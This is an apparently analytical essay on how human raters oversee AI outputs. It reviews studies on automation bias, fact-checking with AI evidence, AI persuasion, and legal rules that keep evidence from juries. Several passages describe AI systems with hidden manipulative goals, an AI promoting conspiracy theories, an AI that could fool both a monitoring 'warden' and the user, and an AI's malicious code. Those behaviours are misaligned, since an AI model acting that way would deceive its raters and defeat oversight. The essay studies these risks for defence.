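Human translations reached the top group in only 6 of the 15 language pairs that had a human translation, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached it in 14 of 16. Automatic metrics had ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first in every pair but one. Human raters scored it considerably lower than the best systems, possibly because its developers had trained it on similar metrics. Kocmi and colleagues caution that the human translations contained some errors and that raters' stylistic preferences may have influenced the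 results.

*The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (Kim, Zouhar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that ESA scores can't settle whether machine translation has now overtaken ordinary professional work. The researchers collected 18,420 judgments from ten professional translators on the same English-to-Korean test set. Some segments appeared alone, some in a document translated by a single system, and some in a mixed document that combined several systems' translations. Names, technical terms and the level of politeness can change from one paragraph to the next in a mixed document, so it should have scored lower if raters were judging the document as a whole.

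| What raters saw | Average score | Errors marked per segment | Seconds per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment alone | 85.6 | 2.36 | 76 |
| Coherent document | 86.1 | 2.31 | 61 |
| Mixed document | 86.9 | 2.37 | 56 |

The mixed documents did no worse than the coherent ones, and raters didn't mark more errors near the joins. Kim and colleagues treated any difference below three points as equivalence, which is a generous margin when the top four translations of coherent documents were all within three points of one another. But the mixed documents did slightly better, so a stricter margin wouldn't make the method look more reliable.

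Raters could see the problem when asked about it. In a separate check, three raters compared 102 pairs of passages, each with one coherent and one mixed passage, and chose the one that read like the work of a single translator. They picked the coherent passage 87.3% of the time. Kim and colleagues conclude that the fault lies in the protocol rather than in the raters. This may give the raters too much credit, since an inconsistent passage is easier to find when it sits next to a consistent one and you know what to look for. The conclusion does have some indirect support. Scores for isolated segments predicted 52% of the variation in scores for mixed documents but only 20% for coherent ones, which suggests that raters did use the context when it made sense, though hardly any of whatever they noticed affected the scores.

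The raters in the 2018 retest chose between two versions of an entire article, so their impression of the whole could decide their vote. ESA raters judge one segment at a time, and a paragraph in a mixed document may be fine by itself. Kim and colleagues explain that the field settled on segment scores because raters disagreed too much when they gave a document one overall score. Scoring segments in context also takes little time, as the table shows, but it doesn't seem to produce a judgment of the whole document. Kim and colleagues add that training on such scores is unlikely to teach a system to translate documents well. A system that changes a festival's name halfway through a document would lose little or nothing in its score.

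The experiment covers one language pair, and mixing translations produces only one kind of fault. Mixing can't create the errors a single system makes, such as linking a pronoun to the wrong noun, and ESA raters may be better at catching those.

WMT (2026) announced that it would change its method again, with raters comparing several translations with the document in view. The page for its automatic-evaluation task specifies a contrastive form of ESA. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had tested such a method on English-to-Japanese translations in *Contrastive ESA*. Raters see up to four translations of a document side by side and are told to check that details such as technical terms stay consistent throughout. Showing three translations at once instead of one cut the time per segment from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the average disagreement between two raters fell from 20 points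 to 17. However, a translation scored about half a point lower when a stronger one was shown beside it.

This should help with inconsistency, because raters are now explicitly told to look for it and often have a more consistent version to compare. But they still score each segment separately, and Zouhar and colleagues didn't test the method on deliberately mixed documents. The campaign's results won't easily show whether it helps, either. According to *In the Blind* (2026), the released data contain 102,060 rated items and 561,481 marked errors, but the error-type field is always empty, so it's impossible to tell from the labels how many of those errors were inconsistencies, such as one festival given two names.

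## Fact-checkers who see an AI's evidence but not its verdict

The translation raters lost evidence and gained no protection. When raters work with an AI assistant, hiding the assistant's conclusion is more promising. People who work with machines are prone to automation bias, assuming the machine is right and paying too little attention to anything that contradicts it. A rater who sees only the sources the assistant found has less to defer to.

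Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this idea at Google DeepMind. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labeled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct. An AI fact-checker built on Gemini 1.5 Pro split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out verified quotes, explained what they implied, and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed.

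The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Online raters, who could also search the web, were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and a majority vote of the raters beat it by about 11 points. Jain and colleagues therefore kept the AI's verdicts where it was confident and looked for the best way to help people judge the rest. They divided raters into ten groups of about 72 and showed most groups some part of the AI's report.

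| What raters saw | Accuracy, all 280 sentences | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI report | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row and the AI's own accuracy.)

Raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts did about 15 points better than unaided raters when the AI was right, but about 16 points worse when it was wrong. Raters who saw only the quotes got roughly half of the benefit and none of the harm. The page warned raters in several places that the report could be misleading, but this didn't prevent the harm. Adding the AI's confidence score, which was low for all of these sentences, made little difference. In a separate test, Jain and colleagues offered to double raters' pay if they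 reached 80% accuracy, but raters who saw the verdicts still did much worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong.

The AI seems to have helped raters by selecting quotes. Raters who saw only the raw search results spent the longest on each sentence but did no better than unaided raters. Another group saw a one-turn debate, in which the AI argued for opposite verdicts in two full reports. Their accuracy was 64.9%, and they did about as well as unaided raters both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. They may have ignored the reports, which were twice as long as anything the other groups saw. The AI also had no training in arguing both sides.

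The evidence that verdicts do harm is stronger than the evidence that quotes help. The fall in accuracy when the AI was wrong is very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001). The overall gain from quotes is less certain (p = 0.023), especially since it was the only significant gain among nine comparisons with unaided raters. The overall difference between the second and third rows of the table isn't statistically significant. Jain and colleagues divide the sentences by whether the AI was right, not by whether the sentence was true, so these figures don't separate false acceptances from false rejections.

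The gain from quotes also disappeared with practice. In a later round, unaided raters from the same pool had improved to 74.1% accuracy on the 280 sentences, and quotes no longer helped. The full report with verdicts and confidence lowered their accuracy to 70.0%. This complicates the study's main result. Accuracy over all 1,918 sentences had risen from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3% when unaided raters handled the difficult sentences, and to 91.3% when raters had quotes. The raters with quotes worked later and included people who had already taken part, so practice may explain some of the two-point gain from quotes. In the later round, the combined accuracy was 90.3% without quotes and 90.5% with them.

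The AI's developers had trained it to find good evidence, and nobody was trying to manipulate these raters. Its quotes could be useful even when its verdict was wrong. An AI trying to get a false claim approved could pick genuine but misleading quotes, as WebGPT's developers feared, and hiding its verdict would not prevent this.

### Hiding only the confidence and the ranking

A milder restriction is to show raters an AI's possible answers but not which one it ranks highest. In Shi and colleagues' study of safety-related tasks, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, in random order, each with a short rationale. The researchers withheld the model's ranking and confidence because both can encourage raters to defer to the model.

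Raters still made many of the same mistakes as the model. On questions that Sonnet got wrong when working alone, groups of three raters were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% with the candidates. On questions that Sonnet got right, the candidates raised accuracy by 7.3 points. When the model's first choice was wrong but the list contained the right answer, raters rarely found it. On a lie-detection dataset, only 11% of those who picked a listed answer picked the right one. The model's first choice was probably also the answer with the most convincing rationale, so hiding the ranking did little to conceal which answer the model preferred.

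For an AI agent's plans of action, the results do separate the two kinds of error. Groups who saw the candidates missed 18.8% of the detailed unsafe plans, compared with 10.3% for groups without help, but they wrongly rejected fewer safe ones. That is the wrong tradeoff when actions are dangerous. Again, differences between the groups may explain part of this.

Xu and colleagues had better results with two candidate answers. On questions where GPT-5-mini had low confidence, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% unaided to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. Most of the gain came from people adopting correct suggestions. Where the suggestions were wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be chance, so there was no sign of harm. But the test was small, and unaided people did so badly that their accuracy had little room to fall.

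### An AI that is right nine times out of ten

The obvious objection to hiding a good AI's verdict is that doing so should lower accuracy. The verdict is usually correct, so it is evidence as well as a cue, like the team names in the basketball experiment.

Suppose an AI checks 1,000 claims and gets 900 right, and that raters perform as they did in Jain and colleagues' experiment. Raters who see the full report would then be right 86% of the time when the AI is right and 45% of the time when it is wrong. Raters who see only quotes would be right 79.3% of the time when the AI is right and 64% of the time when it is wrong.

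| What raters see | Claims judged correctly | AI errors caught (of 100) | Correct AI verdicts rejected (of 900) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes, reasoning and verdict | 819 | 45 | 126 |
| Quotes only | 778 | 64 | 186 |

The objection is correct within limits, since hiding the verdict loses 41 correct judgments. At these rates, hiding it improves accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 74% of the time. The AI's accuracy was below that level on the 280 difficult sentences, but not here.

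But both groups of raters do worse than the AI alone, which gets 900 claims right. If the rater's answer is final and the only aim is to get the most claims right, the developer should drop the rater. The reason to keep one is to catch some of the AI's 100 errors, and raters who can't see its verdict catch more.

The developer can use those catches without accepting all the false alarms. Suppose the AI's verdict stands unless the rater disagrees, and an expert who is always right settles every disagreement. If raters see the verdict, the expert reviews 171 claims and 945 final answers are right. If they see only quotes, the expert reviews 250 claims and 964 final answers are right. Hiding the verdict adds 79 expert reviews and prevents 19 errors, or about four reviews per error prevented. That may be too much extra work for trivia, but it would be worthwhile for a claim that a new drug is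 safe.

The example's rates come from sentences on which the AI was unsure. An AI that is right 90% of the time will make some of its mistakes with high confidence, and the quotes it selects in those cases may be more one-sided. If so, raters who see only the quotes would catch fewer than 64 errors.

### Twenty minutes of research

Another possible remedy is to show raters the verdict and give them enough time and material to check it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues tried this in *Confirmation bias* (2025), with 106 freelancers and 48 two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and translation into Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct. They then read GPT-4's answer and argument, knowing that the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and gave a second estimate.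 After about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools, they gave a final estimate.

GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly and participants answered 74% correctly, so after about 1,700 hours of research in total, participants did no better than if they had copied the AI every time. Half of them also received a list of research questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer. Their accuracy was 73%, not significantly different from the other group's 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

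Participants became more confident in the AI's answer after researching it, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor information that supports what one already believes. An argument for a wrong answer usually contains many true statements. Someone who checks a few of them and finds them true may trust the conclusion more, even though they haven't checked the faulty step. The pattern persisted in a second wave of participants, who earned an extra $15 for each right answer.

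Confirmation bias is a plausible explanation, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The questions GPT-4 gets wrong may also be ones where the material online is misleading, in which case people who had never seen the AI's answers would get them wrong too. Testing this would require many people to research the same questions without seeing those answers. Recchia and colleagues had only ten such people, whom they recruited separately. These ten averaged 73%, much like everyone else, but their scores varied far more. Two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who saw the AI's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%. Perhaps seeing the AI's answers moved both good and bad researchers closer to the AI's own score of 75%, though ten people are too few to be sure.

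In an earlier experiment, 192 people questioned GPT-3.5 in conversation, without access to other sources. Their final answers were 71% accurate, significantly below the model's 75%. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. Reading these had no significant effect on overall accuracy, but in an exploratory analysis it made people more accurate when the model was wrong. Seeing arguments for the other answer may therefore counteract the influence of a verdict the rater already knows, as it did in the debate experiments.

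Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed a more encouraging result from 2022, which seemed to show successful oversight. Samuel Bowman and colleagues had found that people who could talk with an AI model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people without it. Participants credited tactics such as cross-examining the model. But on the exam-style factual questions, they sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that led to right answers and 5.6 in those that led to wrong ones. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often answered from their own knowledge when they had it and otherwise deferred to the model.

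Conversations might also be longer simply because the questions were harder, so the message counts can't show how people decided. The pattern also didn't appear in the questions about long stories. But if the explanation is right for the factual questions, the advantage will shrink as models learn what people still know better. In the version of the paper published in 2026, Recchia and colleagues add that their null results concern simple methods and reveal little about the promise of scalable oversight in general.

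### Judging before the AI's answer appears

A developer can ask raters to commit to a judgment before revealing the AI's answer, much as some forensic laboratories reveal the case file only after the first analysis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and other ways of making people think before deferring to an AI. Its 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement for the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Some saw a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others either decided first and could revise their choice after seeing the suggestion, had to wait 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it.

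Taken together, the three designs that delayed the suggestion made people less likely to follow it when it was wrong. They didn't eliminate the problem, and participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The benefit also went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking. These limits could be a serious problem in rating work, where people repeat the same task for hours and may start entering a careless first answer just to see the AI's.

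*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with an AI tool. Some saw the AI's findings from the start, and others had to record a provisional reading first. Those who recorded a reading first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. So they avoided some of its mistakes but also rejected some of its correct advice, and they found the tool less useful. They didn't take longer, despite the extra step.

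Committing first seems to have made the radiologists give all advice less weight, rather than helping them tell good advice from bad, though with so few participants this is only suggestive. If so, its effect on accuracy depends on how often the AI is right, as does the effect of hiding the verdict.

Recchia and colleagues' participants also gave an estimate before they saw the AI's answer, but their confidence in wrong answers still grew. They gave that estimate before doing any research, when their average was close to 50-50, so they had hardly any judgment to defend, unlike a radiologist who has examined an X-ray. Raters who need to look things up should probably do the research and record an answer before they see the AI's. Recchia and colleagues didn't test that order, and Shi and colleagues include judging before seeing the AI's answer among the ideas that still need testing for AI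 oversight.

Even if a rater later adopts the AI's answer, the first answer stays on record as an independent judgment, and the developer can send disagreements to an expert, as in the example above. The rater probably shouldn't decide which ones to send. When the radiologists in Fogliato's study disagreed with the AI, those who had committed to a reading first were less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

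## Shorter conversations with a persuasive AI

In research on AI persuasion, researchers instruct a model to change someone's mind, whereas the AI fact-checker in Jain and colleagues' experiment wasn't trying to mislead its raters. Some persuasion studies directly test whether people are safer when they see less of the AI's output.

Most people in these experiments aren't in a rater's position, though. Someone who gives an opinion on a tax or picks an investment in a study has no criteria to apply and little to lose by going along with the AI. A trained rater has criteria and a reason to be suspicious, as did the maintainer who rejected Claude Mythos 5's malicious code. These effect sizes therefore can't be used as estimates of m, the chance that manipulation succeeds on a rater. They are better evidence about what makes an AI persuasive and what happens when researchers remove some of those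 features.

### Seven turns or one message

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults take part in experiments with 19 AI models, from small open ones to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. In each conversation, the model tried to persuade the participant of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after. They could leave after two turns, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

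Some participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5, so the message still had 71% of the conversation's effect for GPT-4o and 66% for GPT-4.5. Cutting only the later turns of a conversation might reduce persuasion even less. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) measured people's acceptance after each of five turns. In its basic version, acceptance rose after the first turn but did not change significantly from one later turn to the next.

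Much of the models' persuasiveness came from the number of factual claims they made. Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to moral values. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

The researchers also used an AI model to check 466,769 of these claims, and it rated 81% of them accurate. But accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In another test, a reward model chose from at least 12 possible replies the one it predicted would change the participant's mind most. This made open models 2.3 points more persuasive and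 lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

The false claims may be a by-product of saying more rather than what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The most persuasive setups averaged about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, while the average setup made 5.6, with 16% inaccurate. So people talking to the most persuasive AI hear about seven times as many false claims as with the average setup, but also more than three times as many true ones.

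### An AI held to human speed

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, averaged eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, compared with 6.9 for professional canvassers and 4.7 for ordinary online workers. The AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

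The debaters took 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. So in a second study, the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, to the same level as that of debaters who had by then received about eight hours of coaching.

This is a direct test of a cap on message size. The cap reduced persuasion, but only modestly given how severe it was. Messages shrank by more than four fifths and factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, yet about 70% of the persuasive effect remained. The number of turns hardly changed. Message length and delay changed together, so some of the reduction may have come from giving people a minute and a half to think between messages.

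The cap also shows why it is hard to limit persuasion without limiting evidence. A rater who has to decide whether a piece of code is safe needs facts about it, and an AI persuades by supplying facts, or things that look like facts. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why more claims persuade more. Each claim might add a little weight, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular person, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. A cap removes a cue if people are partly responding to the length of the list, but if each claim adds weight, it removes claims the listener was reasoning from.

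Some of the data suggest that participants took the number of claims as a cue. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also nearly as likely to feel that their partner had "lied or made things up" when few of the claims were false as when many were. But they were giving opinions, and checking claims wasn't their job. The best argument for a cap is that a rater with ten minutes might be able to check most of 12 claims but not most of 37, though neither set of experiments tests this.

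Suppose the cap lowers the share of bad outputs that a rater would catch without manipulation from 0.9 to 0.6, as in the earlier example, and cuts the success rate of manipulation by 30%, as much as it cut opinion change. By the break-even rule, the capped rater then does better only if manipulation succeeds more than 62.5% of the time without the cap. The 30% is a guess for raters, because it comes from changes in opinion and raters have to act on what they read. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type and found that their effects on attitudes didn't predict their effects on behavior such as signing a petition.

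Two other findings make AI persuasion look less alarming for politics, but they offer little reassurance about raters. The first is that the effect fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Raters, though, record their verdicts within minutes, before the effect has had time to fade.

The second is that persuasive conversations are rare in ordinary use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday tasks. For some of them, the chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. After eight weeks, only 60% of that group had seen the topic mentioned, and the group's views had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after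 a single openly persuasive conversation. Keeping people away from persuasion evidently protects them, but raters have to see the output they judge.

### A cap on correction

A persuasive AI can also talk people out of beliefs they already hold. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the effect persisted two months later. In *Just the Facts* (2026), they removed parts of the conversation one at a time to see which parts caused the effect.

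Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, and the AI argued against it. In the standard version, belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning, it used stories and appeals to empathy, and belief fell by only 3.8 points. Nothing else they removed made a detectable difference. When they told the AI to be brief, its replies were about half as long and made about a third fewer claims, but belief fell by 13.8 points, if anything more than in the standard version. The AI had mostly cut the friendly remarks and kept the evidence. In a second experiment, a single message tailored to the participant's belief kept about 79% of the effect of a full conversation.

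| Restriction | What the AI was trying to change | Share of the effect that survived |
|---|---|---|
| One 200-word message instead of a conversation | Political opinions | 66–71% |
| Human-length messages at human speed | Political opinions | About 70% |
| One tailored message instead of a conversation | Belief in a conspiracy theory | 79% |
| Replies half as long | Belief in a conspiracy theory | No detectable loss |

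The table doesn't establish that caps weaken manipulation without also weakening correction. The 79% could plausibly be anything from 58% to 101%, and the test of shorter replies could reliably detect only a loss of more than about half the effect. The caps also differ in severity. An AI under a length limit still chooses what to leave out. The debunking AI kept its evidence, but an AI defending a false claim would presumably keep whatever was most persuasive.

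The same kind of conversation can also spread conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited people who were unsure about a theory and told GPT-4o to argue for or against it. Belief rose by 11.9 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against. Participants rated the AI that promoted the theory as more informative and its arguments as stronger, so asking people which conversation helped them would have favored the misleading one.

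The researchers then told the model to use only accurate arguments, without limiting how much it could say. Belief in the theory now rose by only 4.6 points when the model argued for it, but still fell by 11.0 points when the model argued against it. Requiring accuracy therefore weakened the misleading side much more than the honest one, which a limit on length probably can't do. But this depends on the model obeying the instruction, and an AI that was trying to deceive its raters would not obey it.

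After GPT-4o had promoted a theory, a second conversation corrected its false claims and reduced belief in the theory by 15.4 points, to below where it had started. Under a strict limit on exposure, these people would have had the first conversation but not the correction.

### When one answer is right

The persuasion study closest to rating work uses questions with right answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers on a ten-question quiz. During the quiz, a chat partner argued for one of each question's two options, which was correct about half the time. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for persuading them.

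Participants chose the right answer 88.6% of the time when Claude argued for it and the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for that. For a rater, these would be a false rejection rate of 11.4% and a false acceptance rate of 45.7%. Both rates are close to those from the student consultancies about science fiction stories. People also get some quiz questions wrong without being persuaded, but participants chose the wrong answer only 35.4% of the time when humans argued for it.

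Claude became less persuasive as the quiz went on, but the human persuaders did not. Liu and colleagues suggest that people comply less once they notice the AI is unreliable. If so, more exposure to the same system protects people, and a rule that hides which system wrote each output would remove that protection. However, the quiz made the unreliability unusually easy to notice, because the AI argued for the wrong answer in about half of the questions. Raters would have little chance to notice it in a system that misled them once in a thousand outputs.

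### Adding a warning instead of removing information

Telling people that they are talking to an AI, or that it is trying to persuade them, seems to do little by itself to make them less persuadable. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the conversations work even when people think the AI is a human. In *Just the Facts*, telling participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference.

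Warnings about particular messages look more promising. *LLM Wardens*, by Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), tests a second AI, the warden, which monitors the conversation as it happens and sends the user private advice when it detects possible manipulation. The warden can't block or change anything, so the user still sees everything the first AI writes.

The 120 participants each made four decisions with an AI's help: which of two candidates to hire, how much access to give a coding assistant, which business plan to present to a board, and which fund to invest in. In two of the four, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting the weaker candidate hired or gaining access to all of the user's personal files. Half of the experimental conditions included a warden.

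The AI with a hidden goal achieved it 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one, even though the warden was a weaker model than the AI it was watching. The reduction was between 38 and 45 percentage points for three of the decisions, but only 19 points for hiring, which was not statistically significant.

When the first AI was honest, the warden reduced the share of good decisions by 8.6 points. It sometimes flagged an ordinary discussion of a candidate's weaknesses as steering, or an honest recommendation of the best fund as pressure. Some of these false alarms did little harm. For example, users who became wary of giving the coding assistant access to a folder often offered to paste in the text it needed.

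Half of the AIs in the study were manipulative, and a warden helps less if manipulation is rarer. If giving in to manipulation and wrongly rejecting honest advice do equal harm, these figures make a warden worthwhile only when more than about one conversation in five is manipulative. If only 10 conversations in 1,000 are, the warden prevents three or four bad decisions and causes about 85. It is then worthwhile only if giving in to manipulation does at least about 24 times as much harm as rejecting honest advice. Granting access to someone's entire computer might meet that condition, but most everyday choices wouldn't.

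The timing and format of a warning also matter. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with an AI that used flattery, brand favoritism and other manipulative tactics. Simple warnings at the moment of manipulation cut the rate at which people followed the AI's recommendations from 71.7% to 53.7%. Briefings beforehand and warnings that required a written response had no significant effect. The warnings didn't make people better at reporting manipulation, and 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message.

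The warden gave reasons for its advice, which may matter. In simulations where other AI models played the users, manipulation succeeded 23 percentage points more often when the warden could send only a fixed alert instead of an explanation. If people respond the same way, much of the protection comes from one AI arguing against another. Wachowiak and colleagues used an honest warden, and the manipulative AI's published instructions don't mention the warden. An AI that knew about the warden might write messages to fool both the warden and the user.

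## Evidence kept from juries

A warning leaves the misleading message in view. American courts usually try to remove it instead. The judge keeps some relevant evidence from the jury. If jurors hear it anyway, the judge tells them to disregard it.

The U.S. House's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2024) contains the rules Congress enacted for federal trials in 1975, as amended to December 2024. Four of them serve mainly to prevent wrong verdicts. Under Rule 403, a judge may exclude relevant evidence if a danger such as unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value as proof. Evidence is unfairly prejudicial if it tends to make jurors decide for an improper reason, often an emotional one. For example, a photograph of a mutilated body may show where the wounds were but also make jurors want to punish somebody.

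Rule 404 bars evidence of a person's character, including past crimes, when a party uses it to suggest that the person acted in character. A prosecutor can't argue that a man probably robbed the safe because he has stolen before, but may use an earlier theft to show that he knew how to open one. Rule 802 bars hearsay, a statement made outside the trial that a party offers as proof of what it asserts, unless one of many exceptions applies. If a neighbor testifies that Ann said she saw the defendant rob the safe, nobody can cross-examine Ann. Rule 702 requires the party calling an expert to show that the expert's methods are probably reliable and that the opinion applies them reliably, because jurors who can't assess a method may trust the expert's credentials instead.

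Other rules hide good evidence for reasons unrelated to accuracy. What a client admits to a lawyer may be the best evidence in the case, but courts exclude it so that clients will speak frankly. They exclude settlement offers largely to encourage settlements, and evidence from illegal searches to discourage such searches. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005), in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, separate these rules from the ones that protect accuracy. The difference matters for understanding the experiments, because people who break a rule that hides good evidence may reach more accurate verdicts.

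### Bentham's objection

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham attacked nearly all of this in his *Rationale of Judicial Evidence* (1827). He thought courts should hear all relevant evidence unless the delay, expense or distress of hearing it would outweigh its value. If evidence might mislead, he wanted the people deciding the case to get guidance on how much weight to give it. He also opposed lawyer-client privilege, arguing that an innocent client has nothing to fear from losing it.

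An invented example supports his position. Suppose the other evidence leaves a juror evenly balanced, and the defendant's criminal record, properly weighed, should raise the probability of guilt to 67%. A juror who never hears about the record stays at 50%, 17 points too low. A juror who hears about it and overreacts might go to 80%, only 13 points too high. If the aim is to get as close as possible to 67%, hiding the record helps only when jurors would go past about 83%. A mild tendency to overrate a kind of evidence is therefore a poor reason to hide it.

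But jurors must either convict or acquit. If they convict only at 90% certainty, a juror whom the record would properly move from 50% to 67% acquits with or without it. Hiding the record does prevent a conviction by a juror who would have overreacted and moved to 91%. A high standard of proof therefore makes it less harmful to hide the prosecution's weaker evidence, though hiding it still lets guilty people go free when the record would rightly have led to a conviction.

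Modern defenders of exclusion also point out that Bentham took the supply of evidence as given. *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other* (Sklansky, 2013) describes the argument that the hearsay rule makes parties produce more reliable evidence. A lawyer who can't use the neighbor's report has a reason to bring Ann to court. A similar defense of the character rule holds that trials deter crime better when they depend on evidence that people can avoid creating by not committing a new crime. Sklansky doubts that parties always respond to such incentives. Still, the argument suggests a good use for restriction in AI oversight. If raters refuse to consider a system's summary of its own tests, its developers have a reason to supply the test results, just as Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor has to investigate better when the judge demands more certainty.

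Another reply to Bentham is that guidance doesn't work because people can't give evidence less weight on request. Psychologists have tested this many times, mostly by asking people to give a piece of evidence no weight at all.

### Judges who ruled evidence out and used it anyway

Courts often assume that judges, unlike jurors, can ignore information they shouldn't consider. Wistrich and colleagues tested 265 sitting judges at five educational conferences, giving each judge several short cases to decide. For each case, some judges also saw information they were not allowed to use.

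| Case | Forbidden information | Decision without it | Decision with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost arm | Plaintiff had demanded $175,000 to settle | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| Lost arm | Plaintiff had demanded $10 million to settle | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| Film contract | Plaintiff's taped admission to his lawyer | 55.6% for plaintiff | 29.2% for plaintiff |
| Sexual assault | Accuser's sexual history | 49.1% convict | 20.0% convict |
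| Injured arm | Plaintiff's old fraud convictions | $778,000 | $685,000 |
| Drug sentence | What the defendant revealed under a promise of protection | 78 months | 85.9 months |
| Police search | Drugs and a murder weapon found in the car | 23.9% approve | 27.7% approve |
| Armed robbery | Confession after police ignored requests for a lawyer | 17.7% convict | 20.7% convict |

(Dollar figures and sentences are averages. In the contract, assault, fraud, sentencing and robbery cases, the last column covers only judges who had themselves ruled that the information could not be used.)

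In the contract case, a consultant claimed that a film studio had promised him a producer's credit. On the tape, he told his lawyer that he had been too nervous to ask for it. Judges who ruled that the tape was privileged decided against him about as often as judges who allowed it. The settlement demands changed average awards a lot, but median awards moved less, from $600,000 to $500,000 and from $700,000 to $1 million. The effect of the old fraud convictions was weaker and could be due to chance (p = 0.075).

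Not all of these judges were reasoning badly. Wistrich and colleagues call the tape the single best piece of evidence in the contract case, so a judge who let it count probably came closer to the truth while breaking the rule. The settlement demands and the accuser's sexual history are more worrying. A lawyer can name any figure in a demand for strategic reasons, and Wistrich and colleagues note that an accuser's sexual history is often of doubtful relevance and may sway decisions mainly through stereotypes.

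The judges succeeded in the last two cases. The robbery confession was strong evidence, since it included a detail that the police had not told the suspect, yet it barely changed the conviction rate. In the search case, judges who knew what the police had found were hardly more likely to approve the search than judges asked for a warrant beforehand. Wistrich and colleagues suggest that judges may decide about searches by rules of thumb, such as refusing to rely on an officer's vague claim to have smelled drugs. If so, following a fixed rule may protect people from irrelevant information better than trying to ignore it. But each of these groups had only about 50 judges, so an effect of ten percentage points would probably have gone unnoticed.

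A judge sitting without a jury has to inspect disputed evidence and then ignore whatever is inadmissible when deciding the case. In a jury trial, the judge screens the evidence and the jury gives the verdict. Wistrich and colleagues recommend a similar separation for settlement talks, with a different judge taking over if the talks fail. Likewise, a company that removes misleading material from AI outputs should have different people rate what is left.

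### Telling jurors to disregard it

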